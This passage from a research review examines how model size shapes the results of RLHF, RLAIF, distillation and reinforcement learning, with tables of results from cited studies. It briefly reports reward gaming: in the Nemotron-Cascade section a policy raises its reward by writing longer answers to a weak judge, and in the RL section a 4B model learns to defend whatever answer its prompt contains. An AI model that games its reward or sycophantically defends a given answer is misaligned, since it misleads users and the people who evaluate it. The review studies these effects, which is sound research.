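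Bai and colleagues expect that forgetting explains part of the pattern, because earlier research found that larger models lose fewer old skills when they learn new ones. Their reward models showed a similar difference. When they increased the weight on harmlessness labels from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one. Developers who combine labels with different aims, such as human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness, may therefore need to balance them more carefully when the reward model is small.

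In an earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues also found that the benefits of modest interventions grew with model size, and that these interventions did not harm the performance of large models.

Newer evidence doesn't show that small models must lose general ability. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of weak answers that no person had labelled. Both models improved, and the smaller one gained slightly more. A 3B model from 2024 is also far more capable than one from 2022, so we can't use the old results to predict the size at which the losses should stop today.

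Forgetting is still a problem, though. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for choosing preference pairs that cause less forgetting, tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Anthropic's human labels. These two models are too close in size to show whether smaller ones forget more.

### Small students and strong teachers

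Size has a clearer effect when a teacher model's written answers replace human ones. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama students, from 0.5B to 70B parameters, on solutions to the 7,500 MATH training problems.

The researchers first compared long and short solutions from two teachers of the same size. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote long solutions that tried different approaches and went back over mistakes, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short ones. They then compared solutions from Qwen2.5 models of 3B and 72B parameters. In each comparison, they kept only problems that both teachers had solved correctly, so wrong answers can't explain the differences.

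The scores below are averages over five maths tests.

| Student | Short solutions | Long solutions | 3B teacher | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |
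| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.5 | 15.8 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.1 | 32.5 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 35.2 | 25.1 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3 | 58.2 | 53.3 | 57.6 |

Every student model with up to 3B parameters did better with short solutions, and every larger student did better with long ones. The evidence against using large teachers for small students is weaker. Li and colleagues say that students of up to 3B don't consistently benefit from large teachers, but both 3B students scored slightly higher with the 72B teacher, and only the three smallest students did worse with it.

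Some of these differences are also very small. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises its score by 3.3 points and the five-test average by 0.67 points. That is more than the 0.6-point difference between long and short solutions for Llama 3B.

The 8B Llama student did worse than the 3B one in three of the four columns, so parameter count isn't the only thing that matters. The two come from different Llama releases, and a student's earlier training may affect what it can learn from a teacher.

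Li and colleagues suspect that small students lack the maths knowledge they need. Training on long solutions hurt a 1.5B Qwen model specialised in maths much less than the general 1.5B model. Base models usually had more trouble than models already trained to follow instructions. The researchers also found that training mostly changed the probabilities of stylistic words such as "wait" and "But", so a weak student could learn to write "wait" without learning to find the mistake that should prompt it.

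The proposed remedy is to mix one long solution with every four short ones, or one solution from the large teacher with every four from the small teacher.

| Training solutions | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Short only | 43.4 | 33.1 |
| Long only | 40.3 | 32.5 |
| One long to four short | 45.9 | 35.1 |
| 3B teacher only | 39.4 | 31.2 |
| 72B teacher only | 39.7 | 32.8 |
| One from the 72B teacher to four from the 3B teacher | 45.8 | 34.7 |

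Mixing helped both students, but how much is uncertain. The researchers picked the one-to-four ratio because it gave Qwen 3B the highest average on the same five tests used to measure the gain. More than half of Qwen 3B's 6.1-point gain over using the 72B teacher alone came from three extra correct answers on AIME and three on AMC 2023, another short competition. The Llama gains of about 2 points are a fairer estimate of the benefit.

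The remedy may also have done more to prevent damage than to teach new skills. Geng and colleagues measured Qwen2.5 3B at 63.1 on MATH without this training. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the model scored 61.0 after training on short solutions, 56.2 after long ones and 64.7 after the mixture. The two teams tested the model differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that fine-tuning on either kind of solution alone made the model worse at the kind of problem it was trained on.

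It's also unclear whether the mixed student learned a style of its own or switched between long and short answers. Its answers averaged 1,249 tokens, compared with 3,385 after training on long solutions and 576 after training on short ones. A student that wrote a typical long answer one time in five and a typical short one otherwise would average 1,138 tokens, so we can't tell from the average alone. Li and colleagues do show one answer from the mixed student that considers an alternative approach and still finishes promptly.

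Later research supports the main finding. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) summarises work in which small students didn't always gain from the strongest teacher and got much worse after training on even a little long data. The second result is hard to reconcile with a remedy that makes a fifth of the data long. The paper also describes a different solution, using a teacher partway between a reasoning model and an ordinary one. Students typically do best with an intermediate setting.

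Li and colleagues tested only maths, using only machine-written solutions. Their results show which of these solutions suit a small student model, but not whether human-written ones would suit it better.

### Reinforcement learning when the rules change

In reinforcement learning, the model practises on its own answers, so it doesn't have to copy a style that is too difficult for it. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, claim more broadly that reinforcement learning teaches rules that carry over to new situations, while SFT mostly teaches a model to repeat its training data. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which is slightly above this report's size limit for a small model.

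One task was a card game in which the model combined four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. For example, a king, an 8, a 4 and a 2 add up to 24 under the training rule. With a king worth 13, they add up to 27, so the model needs a different calculation, such as 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4.

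The other task was finding a route through city streets. The model learned to give compass directions such as "northeast", then had to use "left" and "right" instead. Both tasks had a text version and a version with images. The researchers also changed what the model saw, from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities.

They started reinforcement learning and further SFT from the same fine-tuned model and gave both the same amount of computation.

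| Change between training and test | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Directions, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Directions, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card colour, images | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City, images | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

For the two rows on directions, the figures are the share of individual steps that were right.

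Chu and colleagues based rewards on automatic checks instead of preference labels. A program marked each answer, identified any errors and let the model try again. The results therefore support verifiable rewards, but they don't compare human feedback with AI feedback. Chu and colleagues used only one model, so the experiment can't show an effect of model size.

With the same amount of computation, reinforcement learning raised the score on the changed card game by 5.99 points when the model had up to ten attempts, but by only 0.48 points when it had one. Most tasks outside maths and programming have no program that can prompt the model to try again.

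SFT was also at a disadvantage because all its examples followed a single rule. A model can fit such data perfectly without using the sentence that states the rule. Fitting examples with several rules would have required using that sentence, so the result is weaker evidence against SFT on varied data.

Results on other tasks don't show that the title holds generally. In Karouzos and colleagues' summarisation test, SFT on Reddit posts also improved Llama-3.1-8B's news summaries, though PPO improved them more. Reinforcement learning can also teach shortcuts. For example, Rentschler and Roberts' 4B model learned to defend whatever answer its prompt contained.

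Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning failed completely when they started from the base model, which wrote long, rambling responses that the program couldn't score. It also failed to restore performance under new rules when the model had already gone through too much SFT. The first failure probably matters more for small models, since they tend to be worse at following instructions before training.

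The effect of GRPO also depended on model size in *Technical Report* (2025), which describes training Qwen2.5 models to write code in the programming language Q. After further pretraining and SFT, GRPO improved the 14B and 32B models but usually lowered the 1.5B model's pass rates. A model that rarely solves a problem gets few useful rewards, which would explain a lack of progress but not a decline.

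The paper suggests that models with limited capacity struggle to benefit from this kind of training. That can't be true of every task, because the same algorithm greatly improved Zhao and colleagues' 1.5B Qwen model, mostly by teaching it to write coherent answers. A model that has already learned the format through SFT, as the Q model had, has fewer of these easy gains left.

### AI feedback at several sizes

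*Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Nguyễn and Sie, 2025) comes closest to a multi-size test of RLAIF, with three models under 4B parameters. Nguyễn and Sie trained Google's T5, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 (3.8B) to summarise Reddit posts. They followed Lee and colleagues' method, with AI labels, a reward model built from T5, and PPO.

Three metrics compared the summaries with reference summaries. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the two share, ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, and BERTScore compares their meaning using vectors from another model.

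| Model | ROUGE-1, SFT → RLAIF | ROUGE-L, SFT → RLAIF | BERTScore, SFT → RLAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.0433 → 0.0768 | 0.0389 → 0.0684 | 0.3288 → 0.4030 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0593 → 0.1063 | 0.0701 → 0.0932 | 0.3688 → 0.4129 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.0593 → 0.0826 | 0.1093 → 0.2090 | 0.3705 → 0.4285 |

RLAIF raised every score, but the gains showed no consistent trend with model size. Llama gained most on ROUGE-1, Phi on ROUGE-L and T5 on BERTScore. Nguyễn and Sie emphasise relative improvements of up to 91%, which look large partly because the starting scores were low. For instance, T5's 77% improvement on ROUGE-1 is a rise of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

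Some of the figures must also be wrong. ROUGE-1 counts all the words a summary shares with the reference, and ROUGE-L counts only those in the longest shared sequence, so ROUGE-L can't be higher than ROUGE-1 for the same summaries. It is higher in three of the six cases. The paper also gives T5's size as 223 million parameters in one place and 738 million in another.

Even if the figures were correct, they would be weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the three models also differ in design and earlier training. The study did not include a policy trained on human labels, use human graders or test on an unseen domain. It appeared in a volume shared by eight conferences, outside the main machine learning venues. At most, it suggests that RLAIF can improve a very small summariser.

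The size of the model that gives the feedback can also matter. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on NVIDIA's reasoning models, describes training the same 7B policy with reward models ranging from 7B to 72B. Larger reward models produced better chat scores. With the 7B reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers, and its chat score depended heavily on whether the benchmark corrected for style. With the 72B model, answer length stayed much more stable.

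The 72B reward model also raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by about 3% over the 7B one, while coding results differed by less than 1%. A small policy can therefore benefit from a large source of feedback, even though Lee and colleagues got good summaries from a judge no larger than the policy. A policy probably has less room to exploit a weak judge in short summaries than in open-ended chat. If a study makes the policy and its reward model larger together, we can't tell which of them caused an improvement.

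### Results from 2026 for models under 4 billion parameters

The most encouraging recent result for models under 4B parameters comes from Xia and colleagues' correction for biased labels. The correction brought a 1.5B policy trained mostly on a weak AI judge's labels closer to one trained on correct labels. Labels counted as correct if they agreed with a 30B model, so the result is evidence that a small policy can learn from imperfect labels, but not that AI labels match human ones.

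Much smaller models can be trained on preference labels that don't require a judge. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) covers five models of 70 million to 410 million parameters. A program made the rejected text in each preference pair by damaging a good one: it cut the text off mid-clause, shuffled its sentences or attached a continuation from another text. These labels are nearly free and almost always right. However, a reward model trained on them learns to recognise broken text, which is much easier than choosing between two fluent answers.

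Preference training on very small datasets can be unstable or bring little benefit. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) describes teaching a small model to write sonnets. DPO on 97 pairs, built from sonnets already used for SFT, raised its score by only 0.19, to 41.94. Training on a larger set of 325 pairs, which used just 65 prompts, was unstable and brought no improvement. The paper concludes that preference training needs a large enough model and enough data, but the sonnet comparison changed only the data, so it doesn't show that model size caused the poor results.

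Results from small models may not apply to large ones either. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares how six preference methods change the internal representations of 3B and 4B models, and warns that the patterns may not hold at 70B or above. Bai and colleagues noted in 2022 that results from their small models alone would have suggested that RLHF damages general ability.

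### UltraFeedback is not human data

UltraFeedback is a free dataset that is easy to use with DPO. Language models wrote its answers and GPT-4 scored them. People sometimes describe it as human preference data, a common mistake that makes some small-model studies look like the missing comparison. *Self Improvement variants on DPO* (2025), a student report from Stanford, correctly describes it as a synthetic dataset.

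UltraFeedback's preference labels are machine-generated. If a 0.5B model trained on them performs as well as one trained on pairs scored by a reward model, the result shows that one kind of machine feedback can replace another. A researcher who believes that UltraFeedback is human data could mistake the same result for proof that a very small model doesn't need human labels. Readers can avoid this mistake by checking whether people or models labelled each training set and graded the trained policies.

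The table lists the results on model size. It includes some studies of only one policy size because people often cite them as evidence about small models.

| Study | Policy size | Source of feedback | Test | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Up to 52B | Human labels | General knowledge and coding | Small models lost ability, 13B and 52B gained |
| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | 1.2B and 6B | Reward models trained on another model's labels | Score from the model that gave the labels | The larger policy gained less, and both peaked at about the same KL |
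| Geng and colleagues, 2025 | 3B and 8B | Pairs of weak models' answers | Eight standard tests | Both gained, the 3B model slightly more |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | 0.5B to 70B | Teachers' solutions | Five maths tests | Short solutions were better up to 3B, long ones from 7B |
| Chu and colleagues, 2025 | 11B only | Automatic checks, compared with SFT | Changed rules and images | Reinforcement learning gained, SFT lost |
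| *Technical Report*, 2025 | 1.5B to 32B | Reinforcement learning on coding tasks | Programming in Q | 1.5B usually lost, 14B and 32B gained |
| Nguyễn and Sie, 2025 | T5 to 3.8B | AI labels | Similarity to reference summaries | All gained, with no clear trend |
| *Nemotron-Cascade*, 2025 | 7B only | Reward models of 7B to 72B | Chat, maths and coding | Larger reward models helped in chat and maths |
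| Xia and colleagues, 2026 | 1.5B only | AI labels, corrected with a stronger model's labels | Dialogue | Correction closed about 60% of the gap to fully correct labels |
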